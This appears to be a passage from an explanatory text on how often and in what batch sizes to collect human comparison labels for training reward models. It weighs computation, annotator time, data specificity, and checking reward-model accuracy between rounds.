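Retraining from scratch after each round quickly increases the computation required. If a developer collects equal batches over $m$ rounds and retrains the reward model on all the data each time, it processes $(m+1)/2$ times as many comparisons as it would in a single session. For the periodic method's eight rounds, the factor is about 4.5. Retraining after every batch of 64 would multiply the work by more than 1,500, which is why the online method updates its existing models instead. Asghari and colleagues note that shorter periods give better results, so a developer has to weigh this gain against the added computation.

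Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of people's time. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 Atari labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, and that a training run cost about $25 in computation. At those prices, saving more labels was hardly worthwhile. Saving labels is more valuable when people have to compare long texts, because each comparison takes longer. At two minutes each, the 180,000 choices saved in the DeepMind experiment would have taken people 6,000 hours.

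Many small rounds also take a long time. Collecting 20,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds, and each batch has to come back before the next can go out. If annotators took an hour to return each batch, the project would take 13 days of round-the-clock work. A developer with one large session can send out all the comparisons on the first day and spread them among as many annotators as it can find.

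Later rounds also make the data more specific to one project. The comparisons show outputs from a particular series of policies, and active querying selects those a particular reward model was uncertain about. Melikidze and colleagues found that pairs selected using one reward model also worked well for training a separate reward model and for three ways of training a policy. This is somewhat reassuring about the effect of active querying, but all of these models started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. A developer who selects questions actively should also keep a random set of comparisons for testing, since accuracy on questions chosen for their difficulty is hard to interpret.

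More contact with annotators doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a fault. A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' system reversed the sign of the reward, and the policy learned to write sexually explicit text, which the researchers had told labellers to rate very low. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested that any labeller should be able to stop a training run.

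### When to collect periodically

Periodic collection is a good compromise when the policy will move far from its starting point but labels need careful checking. Collecting labels in a few large batches gives the developer time to find careless annotators, correct the instructions and inspect the reward model before the policy uses it. It also lets the developer fix one part of the system at a time. Ziegler and colleagues recommended this approach and pointed out that it also suits active querying.

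A second round is probably unnecessary for a narrow change of style. For a broader task, the developer can check fairly cheaply by training a policy on the first round, asking people for about 500 comparisons of the new outputs, and measuring how often the reward model predicts their choices. A fall in accuracy from 70% to 60% would be much larger than the sampling error of about 2 points. Some decline is normal, because good outputs are harder to tell apart. Having a second person judge the same pairs shows how much of the decline comes from harder comparisons. If people still agree with one another but the reward model doesn't predict their choices well, another round is worth paying for.

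Researchers differ on how large the first batch should be. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their robotics labels before training began and then gradually slowed the rate, because a policy can learn bad behavior from a poor early reward model. Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches and making them larger, because the first few answers improve the choice of later questions the most. The better choice depends on what will change between rounds. If the policy will train on the reward model straight away, the first batch has to be large enough to make that model usable, but if only the questions will change, a small first batch wastes fewer labels.
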